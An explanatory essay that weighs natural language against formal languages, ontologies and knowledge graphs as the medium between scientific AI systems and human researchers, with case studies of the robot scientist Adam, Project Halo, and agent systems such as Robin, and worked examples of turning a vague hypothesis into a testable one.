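# Natural language as the shared representation between AI systems and human scientists: the case and its main obstacles

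## The proposal and the terms needed to judge it

Scientists who work with AI systems need a shared representation, a form in which each side can record what it knows and can read and change what the other wrote. They might exchange a guess about a mechanism, a reading of some data, or an objection to an argument. For decades most AI researchers expected the shared representation to be a formal language, meaning a notation with fixed rules such as logic or program code, because computers could do very little with ordinary prose. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it plausible that natural language could fill this role instead, so that nobody has to translate science into a special notation first. Natural language means a language people speak and write, such as English, and includes the technical prose of scientific papers.

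*Towards Language-driven Scientific AI* (Gómez-Pérez, 2022) is an early and unusually direct statement of the view. José Manuel Gómez-Pérez, a researcher at the language-technology company Expert.ai, presented it as a personal perspective. It contains no new experiment, so it is best read as a research programme. He posted it in October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when GPT-3 was the usual example of a large language model.

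### What Gómez-Pérez proposed

Gómez-Pérez wanted natural language to be the "core representation, reasoning, and exchange format" between scientific AI and human scientists. A system would use language to express its knowledge, work through problems, and pass on its results.

Other researchers have accepted some of these jobs and rejected others, so it helps to keep them separate. Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues (2023), in *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, cast language models as translators. In their scheme, a model breaks a conjecture into smaller computable modules, which then run inside an automated cycle of hypothesis and experiment. Natural language is the input, and much of the work is computation. *Scaling Science* (2026) keeps natural language for findings that researchers need to review, but suggests that AI systems may eventually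 exchange machine representations directly to avoid writing and parsing sentences. In Gómez-Pérez's 2022 proposal, by contrast, natural language is the main medium for both humans and machines.

The things to be exchanged are hypotheses, claims, reasoning and evaluations. One of the paper's own sample questions shows how they differ: what happens if patients with liver cancer receive the chemotherapy drug ifosfamide after another one, trabectedin, and what happens in the reverse order? A hypothesis is a proposed answer that nobody has yet tested adequately, for instance that the first drug makes tumours more sensitive to the second. A claim is a statement put forward as supported by evidence, such as "patients who took trabectedin first lived longer in this trial". The reasoning is the chain of steps from the trial data to the claim. An evaluation is a judgement on someone else's work, perhaps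 that the trial was too small to show any such thing. (The question is from the paper; the answers are made up.)

Gómez-Pérez conjectured that a language model could produce all this in response to prompts, which are instructions and examples in plain words. A scientist would ask the model for a hypothesis, or for an assessment of a colleague's, much as they would ask a person. According to the paper, nobody had yet explored this approach, and no datasets existed for testing whether a system did such tasks at a human level.

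The case against fixed formalisms came partly from experience. Gómez-Pérez had worked on earlier systems that answered questions in chemistry, physics and biology by following problem-solving methods that experts had modelled explicitly. These systems handled certain types of question well, but the methods were "brittle" and hard to generalise because they covered only the cases that someone had foreseen and written down. AI researchers call the difficulty of putting experts' knowledge into a formal language by hand the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, was already describing it in 1984.

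### What a partner would have to do

Gómez-Pérez wanted a partner that can set its own research goals, design theories and evaluate hypotheses, rather than only answer questions. Most of the further abilities on the list concern communication. The system should explain its reasoning, argue for it by comparing it with other people's and defending it, and situate its findings in the existing literature. It should also take guidance from scientists, give them guidance, and address readers with different levels of expertise.

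Some of the paper's requirements are odder, such as a measurable estimate of the system's proficiency in each topic, so that scientists know when to discount its opinion. The system should also learn to argue by being rewarded for winning scientific discussions. This looks risky as it stands, because a persuasive argument for a false conclusion can win too. The paper also requires truthfulness and evidence, but leaves open how to balance these requirements.

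Gómez-Pérez was frank about the distance still to cover and called the vision "still impossible" with the systems of 2022. The obstacles were specific.

The most familiar obstacle is that language models make things up. GPT-3 often produced text that read well but was false or meaningless, and science needs statements that people can trace to evidence. Gómez-Pérez pointed to SciFact, a 2020 project on checking whether the published literature supports or refutes a claim, and planned to build a wider system for reviewing credibility on the same principle.

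Much of science is also expressed in diagrams, tables and equations. In a paper, these and the text each help the reader understand the others. Diagrams were especially hard for the systems of the day because they are more abstract than photographs. One method turned a diagram's parts and connecting arrows into a graph, but it did not seem to work beyond a few predefined types, such as diagrams of the water cycle and the food chain. Collections of labelled scientific diagrams were scarce, and most were too small to train a large model.

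A system also has to break hard problems into manageable steps. The old expert systems got these steps from people. Gómez-Pérez wanted systems to learn them from data as well, and saw promise in chain-of-thought prompting, a technique published earlier in 2022 in which a model writes a series of short reasoning steps before it answers. Sufficiently large models did better on reasoning tasks with this technique.

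Finally, a language model's knowledge goes out of date. The number of science and engineering articles published worldwide grew from 1.8 million in 2008 to 2.6 million in 2018. A model reliably learns only what appears often enough in its training text, so it may barely learn a new finding or one from a small field. Extra training on one field's papers can help in that field but may make the model worse in others. Gómez-Pérez therefore wanted a system to estimate where its own knowledge is lacking, search for what is missing, check what it finds and revise its beliefs, possibly in real time.

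### Language models, formal languages and the notations between them

A language model is an AI system that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given the words "Penicillin kills", a good one assigns a high probability to "bacteria". More exactly, it estimates the probability of each word (or piece of a word) given all the words before it, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these estimates:

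$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

This formula contains no term for truth, which is one reason a model can produce fluent but false text. Developers now usually train models further to follow instructions and solve problems. This changes the models' behaviour a great deal, but they still generate text piece by piece.

A formal language, in the account that *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives, specifies which statements are valid and attaches an explicit meaning to them. Logic, probability theory, mathematics and computer programs all qualify. Take the English sentence "Every patient received a drug". It could mean that each patient got some drug or other, or that there was one drug which they all got. In logic these are different statements, and a writer has to choose:

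$$\forall p\, \exists d\; \mathrm{Received}(p,d) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \exists d\, \forall p\; \mathrm{Received}(p,d)$$

The left-hand formula means "for every patient there is a drug that the patient received", and the right-hand one means "there is a drug that every patient received". *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* favours formal languages for science because of this clarity. But Sam Rodriques, a founder of the AI research organisation FutureHouse, told Winn in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* that natural language is the real language of science.

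An ontology is a computer-readable list of the kinds of things in a field and the relations allowed between them. A small medical ontology might list patients, drugs and diseases, and allow the relation "treats" only from a drug to a disease. The Web Ontology Language (OWL) is a formal language for writing ontologies (*Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, 2025).

A knowledge graph stores particular facts as nodes, which stand for things, and labelled links, which stand for relations between them. Each link and the two nodes it joins form a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (patient 17, received, trabectedin).

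The liver-cancer question shows how a graph can be "brittle". Suppose a hospital's graph also contains (patient 17, received, ifosfamide). The two triples do not record which drug came first. If the ontology's designers did not provide for order, somebody has to add dates or a new relation and then update the old records. An English case note can record the order with the word "after". But with the graph, software can count every patient who received both drugs without interpreting prose.

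Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. This line is a complete Lean theorem:

`theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The part before `:=` states that two natural numbers have the same sum in either order. The part after it is the proof, which here only cites a fact from Lean's library. If that fact did not prove the statement, Lean would reject the line.

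Language models have also begun to do some of the translating that experts used to do by hand. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* covers several projects that turn ordinary-language descriptions into ontologies, and *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence* (2026) cites Seed-Prover, which turns natural language into computer-verifiable Lean scripts. A laboratory can therefore write in English and keep a formal version of some of the text. Gómez-Pérez's contrast between language and fixed formalisms leaves out this option.

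### How far practice had moved by late 2026

The approach that nobody had explored in 2022 is now a common way to build an AI scientist, meaning an AI system that carries out several stages of research. In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) review systems that read the literature, generate hypotheses, plan and run experiments, and analyse the data, using each result to inform the next decision. Guo and colleagues expect people to remain central to framing problems, critical judgement and accountability.

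Much of what passes between the parts of such systems is text. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes a system in which one agent (a language model with a particular job) combines insights from two papers into a research idea, and another turns the idea into testable hypotheses. A planning agent then writes step-by-step instructions into text files, and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code carries them out. When an experiment fails, a revision agent decides whether to change the idea, change the hypotheses or ask another language model for advice. The idea has a structured format, and each hypothesis must include its claim, datasets, baselines and measurements. Robin and Co-Scientist, two systems that generate biomedical hypotheses, also work more in the language of science than in raw data, according to a computing dean at RMIT University in an article that Stuff republished.

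Individual scientists also use natural language to work with AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists looking for a direction often asked the model to propose one, while those who already had a question typically asked the model to refine or evaluate it. *Science at the Frontier*, OpenAI's summary of the research, reports that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. So at least some scientists, those who had signed up for the plan, now exchange hypotheses and evaluations with AI in natural language.

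*AI in Science*, a September 2026 study by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, was a collaboration between Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. It combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 working scientists in the UK and the US. Almost half of the scientists surveyed said they used some form of AI every day. That share may be too high for scientists in general, because the researchers recruited through online panels, which may over-represent frequent users, as Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

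"Some form of AI" also includes specialised models, such as those that predict protein structure, which scientists used about as much as coding assistants. Codreanu and colleagues found little overlap between the uses of these models and those of language models. Scientists used language models for general analysis, coding and manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions, classifications and generated data. Plain language is therefore only part of what now passes between scientists and AI.

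Respondents who reported a net time saving put it at nearly seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saving on verifying the AI's output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. The survey also found that 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. According to Codreanu, the work of checking varies by field, because formal rules can settle whether a proof is right, but testing a predicted protein function requires making the protein and trying it in a living system.

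## Choosing between natural language and a fixed formalism

Because formal proofs are easy to check, one could reply to Gómez-Pérez that perhaps scientists should write more of their work formally, so that AI systems can check it and build on it directly. Whether that would help depends on what a language can express, how much work it takes to write, whether software can check it, whether a scientist can read it, and how well it handles disagreement and new concepts. The formal approach has succeeded at least once, with a robot that used formal logic to do original biology.

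### Adam and its logical record

The robot Adam studied baker's yeast in a project led by Ross King, then at Aberystwyth University. Biologists knew that yeast makes certain enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) but had not found the genes that encode them. Adam's task was to find these genes, and *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) described how it searched for them.

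Adam held its knowledge of yeast as a logical model of the cell's chemical reactions, written in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. It searched the model for enzymes with no gene attached. For each of these it looked up the genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms, then searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Every match became a hypothesis, such as this one:

`encodesORFtoEC('YBR166C', '1.1.1.25')`

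YBR166C is the catalogue name of a yeast gene and 1.1.1.25 is the standard number of a type of enzyme, so the line means that this gene encodes that enzyme. The robot, Adam, could not observe this directly, so it used the model to deduce that a particular nutrient should affect the growth of yeast that lacks the gene. Adam then repeatedly grew yeast with and without the gene, and with and without the nutrient. It measured growth by how much light the cultures blocked, and it could set up up to 1,000 experiments a day.

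Several genes may be candidates for one enzyme, and then some experiments are much more useful than others. Bayes' theorem shows which. For two rival hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and a result $e$:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid e)}{P(H_2 \mid e)} = \frac{P(e \mid H_1)}{P(e \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

The odds of one hypothesis against another after an experiment are the odds before it, multiplied by how much more probable the result was under the first hypothesis than under the second. Suppose (the numbers are made up) that gene A and gene B are equally likely to encode an enzyme. If A encodes it, yeast without A has a 90% chance of growing slowly; if B does, the chance is 10%. Seeing slow growth moves the odds from 1:1 to 9:1 in favour of A. Growing ordinary yeast leaves the odds unchanged, because it should do well under either hypothesis. Price also matters when choosing an experiment.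 For Adam's work on one group of amino acids, *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* describes the aim as identifying all the missing genes at the lowest total cost.

Adam formed 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. The team verified three of those 12 with manual experiments and found supporting evidence in the literature for six more.

Adam also made a mistake because its formal language was limited. After tests with 11 nutrients, it concluded that the gene YIL033C encodes an enzyme called glutaminase. The gene may do so, but it also encodes part of a protein kinase, an enzyme that regulates other proteins by attaching phosphate groups to them, and this could explain the same growth pattern. Adam never considered this explanation because its model had no way to represent control by kinases. As King wrote in *The Past and Future of AI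 Scientists*, "A scientist can discover only what its language enables it to represent." A paper on mutations in this kinase had appeared in 1990, but it was in English, which Adam could not read.

King's group used logic to record Adam's experiments as well as its biological knowledge. They started from EXPO, an ontology of scientific experiments that Larisa Soldatova and King published in 2006. EXPO supplies general terms for organising, carrying out and analysing experiments in any field. The group then added terms for Adam's work, such as plate layouts and growth curves.

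*On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* (King, Liakata and colleagues, 2011) shows the benefit of a formal record. Adam's record contained 9,312 research units, nested ten levels deep. One path runs from the whole investigation through the study of one enzyme, the work on one gene and the trial of one compound to a single replicate with more than 300 measurements. A logical query could pick out every unit in which yeast without a given gene and ordinary yeast had grown in the same medium. King and colleagues used such queries to compare 20 gene deletions, and found that yeast generally grew better without these non-essential enzymes. They also found that a standard kind of computer model of yeast metabolism failed to predict this result. Neither finding required a new laboratory experiment. With an ordinary notebook, somebody would have had to read thousands of entries and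 guess whether "rich medium" meant the same thing each time.

A formal version can still leave things out. King and colleagues wrote one hypothesis in both English and logic. In English, it is that yeast without the gene YER152C grows differently from ordinary yeast in rich medium. The core of the logical version, `difference_growth(delta_YER152C, wt)`, specifies the two strains but not the medium, which appears only in a separate line about the research unit. Neither version gives the direction of the difference.

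Adam produced detailed records automatically as it ran. Human scientists have to write theirs, and King and colleagues conceded that most reporting standards are a compromise between what would be ideal to record and what a working scientist can reasonably be expected to record. Phillip Lord of Newcastle University had seen the problem in 2006, when he called EXPO "quite nice" on a mailing list but thought its user interfaces needed serious work before scientists would start using it. EXPO also omits the environment in which an experiment ran, although it covers the experiment's design, according to *End-to-End provenance representation for the understandability and reproducibility of scientific experiments*.

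### What it costs to write knowledge formally

Project Halo estimated the monetary cost of the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company, Vulcan, funded the project, hoping to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer new questions across the sciences. *Project Halo* (Friedland, Allen and colleagues, 2004) describes a six-month pilot in which three teams each had to represent, in formal languages, the same 70 pages of chemistry from a university-level course taught in American schools.

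Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo* reports that the project's systems did about as well as people on exam questions about 70 pages of chemistry, but that encoding the material cost $10,000 a page, which comes to $700,000. Xconomy's *Vulcan's "Digital Aristotle" Moves Toward Vision of Computers that Answer Scientific Questions* adds that the engineers who did the encoding did not know enough chemistry to structure the material properly.

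Xconomy reported that Vulcan's contractors later cut the cost to $100 a page. *Project Halo Update* (2010) explains that the next system, AURA, let experts in physics, chemistry and biology write the knowledge base themselves. Mark Greaves, who led Halo in those years, also co-wrote the 2010 paper on the problem-solving methods that Gómez-Pérez came to regard as brittle.

Even with a hundredfold saving, to $100 a page, encoding the 2.6 million science and engineering articles published in 2018 would cost $2.6 billion, assuming ten pages each. The actual cost would probably be higher, because the knowledge in research papers is not settled, as it is in a school syllabus.

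Money was only part of the bottleneck. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that experts often could not put into words the tacit knowledge behind their judgements. A knowledge engineer could not encode this knowledge, however large the budget. Writing in English does not solve this problem, but it spares chemists from learning a notation to record what they can put into words.

### Rodriques on why biology needs language

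Sam Rodriques thinks fixed representations have a deeper problem than cost. His January 2025 opinion piece, *AI Needs Natural Language to Give Structure to Biology*, contrasts the models that AI researchers were building for biology with the discoveries that biologists publish. The models have fixed kinds of input and output. For example, one takes in a protein sequence and produces another protein sequence, while a second takes in a cell's state and a chemical and predicts the cell's new state.

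In a recent paper from *Science* or *Nature*, researchers found an RNA molecule in mice that changes the three-dimensional structure of packaged DNA, which activates genes that neurons need for certain kinds of learning. A protein model, DNA model or cell model cannot represent that. Perhaps someone could build a model that combines RNA with the shape of the genome, but it would be no use for the next paper, in which tumour cells secrete a fatty molecule that stops one type of immune cell from activating another.

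Rodriques worries that "every discovery may need its own representation space". An atom-by-atom simulation of the whole organism would cover everything, but biologists do not yet have a complete model of even one cell. He sees natural language as the only medium that is both structured enough for machine learning and flexible enough for all of biology.

Adam's missing kinase supports him. So, in a way, does the history of ontologies, which people have had to keep extending with new terms. But he is criticizing models with fixed inputs and outputs, and rejecting formal languages in general is a further step. A computer program can represent much more than a protein sequence, and a logician who meets a new kind of process can define a new predicate for it. If definitions are easy to write, needing a new one for each discovery is not a serious problem. The difficulty is getting other people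 to use the new predicate in the same sense, and whoever introduces it will normally have to explain it in English.

There is also a gap between stating a discovery and making one. Rodriques struggles to imagine how a structured model could have come up with these findings. That English can describe them all does not show that a system working in English would have found them. (His organisation, FutureHouse, builds such systems, so he has a stake in the answer.)

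### One finding in English and in triples

Another paper on Rodriques's list makes a good test. It concerns two enzymes that affect sleep. PKA is a kinase, the mammalian relative of the one that misled Adam, and attaches phosphate groups to proteins. Calcineurin is a phosphatase, which removes them. The researchers bred mice that lacked particular genes, and found that enzymes of these two types help to control sleep and waking by regulating proteins at synapses, the junctions between neurons. In one English sentence:

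> In mammals, calcineurin and PKA regulate the sleep–wake cycle by competing at excitatory synapses, on the side that receives the signal.

A simple knowledge graph might hold the same finding as six triples:

```
(calcineurin, competes with, PKA)
(calcineurin, located at, excitatory postsynaptic site)
(PKA, located at, excitatory postsynaptic site)
(calcineurin, regulates, sleep–wake cycle)
(PKA, regulates, sleep–wake cycle)
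(sleep–wake cycle, occurs in, mammals)
```

Both versions have holes, but not all in the same places.

| Question | English sentence | Six triples |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the competition that regulates sleep? | Yes | Lost: each enzyme might act separately |
| Where does the competition happen? | At the synapse | Lost: only the enzymes have a location |
| What do the enzymes compete over? | Unclear | Unclear |
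| Which enzyme promotes sleep? | Missing | Missing |
| Which animals did the researchers test? | Unclear: "mammals", but the experiments used mice | Unclear, for the same reason |
| What is the evidence? | Missing | Missing |
| Can simple software find every claim about PKA? | Only if it knows PKA's other names | Yes, if every entry uses one identifier |

The last row matters in practice. Sparkes and colleagues call Adam's kinase "cAMP-dependent protein kinase", the long name for PKA, so a plain text search for "PKA" would miss it.

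Most of the holes in the English version are easy to fill. Another sentence or two could name the proteins that the enzymes act on, give the direction of each effect and mention the mice. The triples need a change of design. The usual repair is to treat the competition as a thing in its own right and attach everything else to it:

```
(competition 1, participant, calcineurin)
(competition 1, participant, PKA)
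(competition 1, location, excitatory postsynaptic site)
(competition 1, regulates, sleep–wake cycle)
(competition 1, observed in, mouse)
```

This recovers the lost structure, so triples can express the finding. But the ontology must now allow a competition to regulate something, and a search for proteins that regulate sleep must also look inside competitions, or it will no longer find PKA. The meaning of "competition" is still unclear, since the enzymes might compete for one binding site or simply have opposite effects on the same proteins.

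Hedged and negated claims are harder to represent in a fixed formalism. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* lists sentences that share most of their words: protein A activates protein B; it does not; it may; earlier studies reported that it does; we tested this and could not confirm it. A crude program could reduce all of them to (protein A, activates, protein B). King accepts that most large knowledge graphs are too simple for such claims, and recommends richer logics that can handle negation, uncertainty, time and relations among relations. Those logics are harder to write and read.

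### King's case for formal languages

King's main argument in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, published in August 2026, is that only formal languages are clear enough for other people and machines to understand a claim in the same way, combine it with other claims, and repeat the work. Each statement in a formal language has a fixed meaning, so software can test a set of claims for consistency and deduce what follows from them. Prose can be ambiguous or incomplete, and much of its meaning depends on context. Methods sections use phrases such as "overnight", "at room temperature" or "washed thoroughly", and readers fill in the rest from the habits of their field or laboratory.

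The argument for a fixed formalism is most convincing for reproduction. A form that requires a duration in hours prevents a scientist from entering "overnight", and a robot arm cannot act on "thoroughly". Such precision can also make data reusable years later, as happened with Adam's.

A fixed formalism is weaker for exchange. Two laboratories can exchange formal records without loss only if they use the same ontology or someone has mapped one ontology to the other. King and colleagues themselves complained in 2011 that separate fields had built separate standards that represented the same knowledge differently. When Adam's developers wrote their ontology, no general one for logical descriptions of experiments was available. They later aligned it with a broader biomedical ontology, but some of their terms had no counterpart there. English is ambiguous, but two biologists from different institutes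 can start talking in it without first mapping their terms.

Software can establish that a statement is well formed and consistent with the rest of a knowledge base, and Adam's glutaminase conclusion was both. But if the knowledge base omits the right explanation, consistency with it is only weak evidence that the statement is true.

It is harder to say whether natural language or a formalism handles disagreement better. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a knowledge base cannot simply assert both sides of a dispute. Its designers have to record who claims what, or attach probabilities to rival hypotheses, as Adam did. Papers in English can contradict one another for decades and still be usable, partly because the contradictions can go unnoticed. King points out that contradictory claims can survive because they sit in different disciplines or use different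 words. A good formal record would expose these conflicts.

Prose has the clearer advantage in handling new concepts. A biologist can coin a word, use it loosely for a year and define it properly once the experiments are done, whereas a formal system must have a place for the term before it can store anything about it. King calls natural language "indispensable" because it can describe observations before a suitable formal vocabulary exists. He also says that an old problem remains open: how a machine could change its own representational language and invent concepts its designers never specified.

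This brings King closer to Rodriques than their headline claims suggest. King wants to use natural language for new ideas and for explaining why they matter, and Rodriques wants agents that write in natural language but use structured tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Their main disagreement is about where to keep the lasting record. King would keep it in a formal knowledge base, because he cares most about combining claims across millions of papers. Rodriques cares most about the next discovery, which may not fit the existing categories.

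### Cheap translation helps both sides

Language models have made scientific knowledge cheaper to formalize since Project Halo. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, they are remarkably good at extracting entities, relations and measurements from scientific text. King concludes that AI can now overcome the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, with models drafting formal statements for people and other software to check.

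This removes much of the old objection about effort, but some of the effort moves from writing to checking. King notes that extraction is still imperfect where papers have complex tables or figures, or leave conditions unstated. Some errors will also pass any automatic check. Suppose a paper reports that PKA may regulate sleep in rats, and a model records (PKA, regulates, sleep–wake cycle). The triple is well formed, the ontology allows it, and it contradicts nothing. Only somebody who goes back to the paper will notice that the triple omits both the "may" and the restriction to rats.

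The same models also make formalisation less necessary, because software can now work with prose directly. FutureHouse's agent PaperQA2 can search the literature without anyone first encoding the papers at $100 a page. Rodriques reported that by January 2025 FutureHouse had used it to write a cited, Wikipedia-style article on nearly every protein-coding gene in the human genome.

Formal records remain better when an answer has to be complete and repeatable. A query over a hospital's database returns the same list of patients each time, and an auditor can see exactly which criteria it used, whereas a language model reading case notes may miss a patient. Even for extracting information from papers, King thinks specialist programs may still beat general language models when the task requires exhaustive retrieval or applying one fixed set of rules throughout.

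A laboratory can also now put off choosing a formalism. When encoding took a lot of work, it made sense to choose one early and collect data to fit it. Now that translating English into a formalism takes little work, the laboratory can wait and formalise only the claims that somebody wants to compute with. This works only if the English contains the necessary details, since a translator can't recover a temperature that was left out of the original note.

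### Does fluent language amount to knowledge?

The discussion so far treats language as a way to write down what someone knows. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) go further and suggest that language, if it is rich and systematic enough, may itself be an adequate representation of the world for many kinds of reasoning. On this view, the written record is a compressed description of reality, and a neural network trained on it learns to navigate and recombine its contents. Many cognitive scientists and philosophers have instead assumed that robust reasoning needs an internal model of objects and causes, with language as an interface on top. Jimenez and colleagues compare their proposal with flight, where the solution turned out to be a fixed wing rather than a flapping one.

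If they are right, an AI scientist would not need a separate logical model like Adam's to reason, and language could serve as the core representation that Gómez-Pérez wanted. They say that sustained scientific success by language-based systems would support the idea, and there is some evidence of this kind. In 2026, an internal general-purpose OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recounts that outside mathematicians checked and simplified the proof.

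But such successes are poor evidence for English in particular. Jimenez and colleagues describe these models' training data as "linguistic and symbolic", so it includes formal notation as well as prose. Because their prototype, Denario, writes and runs code and analyses datasets, its results cannot show that ordinary language alone would have been enough.

Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West start from nearly the opposite premise, that a language model represents how word forms are distributed in text, not the information people get from reading it. They were one of four groups in the debate *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025). They argue that people make sense of language by reflex, so they easily mistake fluent text for informative text. Their example is Galactica, which Meta trained on scientific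 papers and withdrew after three days because it had been inventing papers and facts. They would prefer a collection of small tools, each built for and tested on a single task.

Eric Schulz and colleagues replied in the same article that this description oversimplifies, because models can combine concepts and criticise their own output after further training. They also argued that a general tool saves scientists the time of building and learning a separate one for every job. They compared a language model to a knowledgeable research assistant who sometimes gets things wrong. Bender's group rejected the comparison because an assistant, unlike a model, can take responsibility for a mistake and learn from it.

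The debate partly reflects the models available at the time, since Schulz's group wrote their first draft with GPT-4 in September 2023. The Erdős result is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models produce form without substance. Bender's point about readers holds up better because it does not depend on how good the models are. A sentence about calcineurin and PKA reads just as smoothly whether or not any experiment supports it. As models improve, their remaining errors may become harder to spot.

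The objection doesn't by itself justify a return to logic, either. Bender's group accepted that language models may be adequate for some linguistic tasks, including machine translation and code generation, and turning prose into formal statements closely resembles both. Their specialised tools also need not be formal in King's sense. For example, a small neural network that classifies cell images may be easy to test even though it contains no explicit statements about cells.

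Samuel Gershman and Matthew Botvinick, another pair in Binz and colleagues' debate, hold that the purpose of basic science is for people to understand nature, and that accurate predictions alone do not achieve this. Readability would therefore matter even if machines became excellent scientists. A logical record like Adam's, at several hundred megabytes, is excellent for queries, but nobody will understand yeast by reading it through, so a person or system still has to explain in words what the yeast was doing.

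## Stating a hypothesis in words that can be tested

The robot Adam's hypotheses all took the form "this gene encodes that enzyme." A hypothesis in English can take almost any form, and researchers do not agree on what counts as one.

### What people call a hypothesis

Wu and Rajtmajer (2025), in *What Are Research Hypotheses?*, trace the word "hypothesis" from Plato, who used it for a claim one accepts temporarily to explore its implications, to the researchers who now build software to find, check and generate hypotheses. They found that these researchers use the word in several ways. Some mean an idea, a broad suggestion meant to inspire further work. Others mean a claim, which may include the findings a paper reports. The word can also mean a whole proposal with background, justification and a test plan, or a formal expression that splits a statement into a context, variables and a relationship.

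Wu and Rajtmajer's examples show how differently the word "hypothesis" is used. One system's "hypothesis" begins "We propose a novel graph-based encoder", which is a plan, so it cannot be true or false. In a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another, the second sentence is always called the "hypothesis", even when it is a textbook fact about sound waves. Another system analysed pairs of tweets and proposed that those naming people, places or organisations tend to get more retweets. This claim could be false, and someone could test it by counting retweets.

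Colleagues in one field can tolerate the ambiguity of "hypothesis" because they share a sense of what it means in context. Software usually learns the definition from labelled examples, and Wu and Rajtmajer note that many technical papers never state one. A program trained on data that labels reported findings as hypotheses will return settled results to a scientist who wanted open questions. Hypotheses also become harder to compare, since a plan to build an encoder and a claim that the encoder improves accuracy have different parts to match. If one system generates single sentences and another generates proposals of several pages, the second may score higher only because its output is more detailed.

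### From a vague sentence to a testable one

Asked Gómez-Pérez's liver-cancer question, about the order of ifosfamide and trabectedin, a model might answer:

> Giving ifosfamide after trabectedin could benefit patients with liver cancer.

This looks like a hypothesis, but hardly any result could count against it. The table shows what it leaves open. (This is an exercise in wording. The choices and numbers are made up, and none of them is a medical claim.)

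| Part | What the sentence leaves open | One way to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Which liver cancer, and how advanced? | Adults with advanced hepatocellular carcinoma, the commonest cancer that starts in the liver, who have had neither drug |
| Intervention | How much of each drug, and how long after? | Four cycles of trabectedin, then four of ifosfamide, at fixed doses and intervals |
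| Comparison | Better than what? | The same drugs, doses and intervals in reverse order |
| Outcome | What counts as a benefit? | Being alive twelve months after joining the trial |
| Direction and size | How much better? | At least 10 percentage points more patients alive |
| Result against it | What would show that it is wrong? | A 95% confidence interval for the difference that lies wholly below 10 points |

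The choice of comparison changes the question most. A trial against trabectedin alone would test whether adding ifosfamide helps, and could succeed even if the order of the drugs made no difference. Gómez-Pérez asked about the order, so the trial has to compare the sequence with its reverse.

The word "after" also hides a trap. Some patients will die or become too ill before they reach the second drug. If the researchers count only the patients who received both, they leave out those who did worst on the first drug, and the two groups may no longer be alike. The hypothesis should therefore be about the planned treatment, and the count should include everyone who joined:

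> Among adults with advanced hepatocellular carcinoma who have had neither drug, a plan of four cycles of trabectedin followed by four of ifosfamide will produce a twelve-month survival rate at least 10 percentage points higher than the same plan in reverse order.

To see what would count against this, let $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ be the shares of patients alive in the two groups, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the sizes of the groups. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is:

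$$(\hat p_1 - \hat p_2) \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n_2}}$$

Suppose 200 of 400 patients are alive in the first group and 192 of 400 in the second. The difference is 2 percentage points and the interval runs from about −5 to 9, so the trial counts against the hypothesis. If the numbers were 25 of 50 and 24 of 50, the difference would be the same, but the interval would run from about −18 to 22 and the trial would be inconclusive. With the vague sentence, an optimist could call both results encouraging.

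The finished version is still ordinary English, so natural language can express a testable hypothesis, though it doesn't force anyone to name a comparison.

### How Robin writes and tests hypotheses

Given the name of a disease, FutureHouse's Robin produces a list of drugs to try, mostly by reading and writing text (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *Robin*). Robin writes general questions about the disease and passes them to Crow, an agent that searches the literature. From Crow's answers it proposes ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, and Crow reports on a laboratory test for each. A language model acting as judge compares the reports in pairs, and Robin selects the test that ranks highest. It then proposes 30 drugs for that test. Another agent, Falcon, writes an evaluation of each drug, including its possible limitations, and the judge ranks the drugs.

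Thirty drugs make 435 possible pairs, and Robin samples 300 of them at random. It turns the judge's choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which gives every candidate $i$ a strength $s_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

A drug with strength 3 should beat a drug with strength 1 in three out of four comparisons. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten hypotheses were also in the experts' top ten. The judge was also more consistent: when shown the same pair again, it made the same choice 88% of the time, while the experts did so 61% of the time. But an AI model had written the judge's instructions from the experts' choices, so the agreement mainly shows how well the judge copied their preferences and is little evidence that the drugs work.

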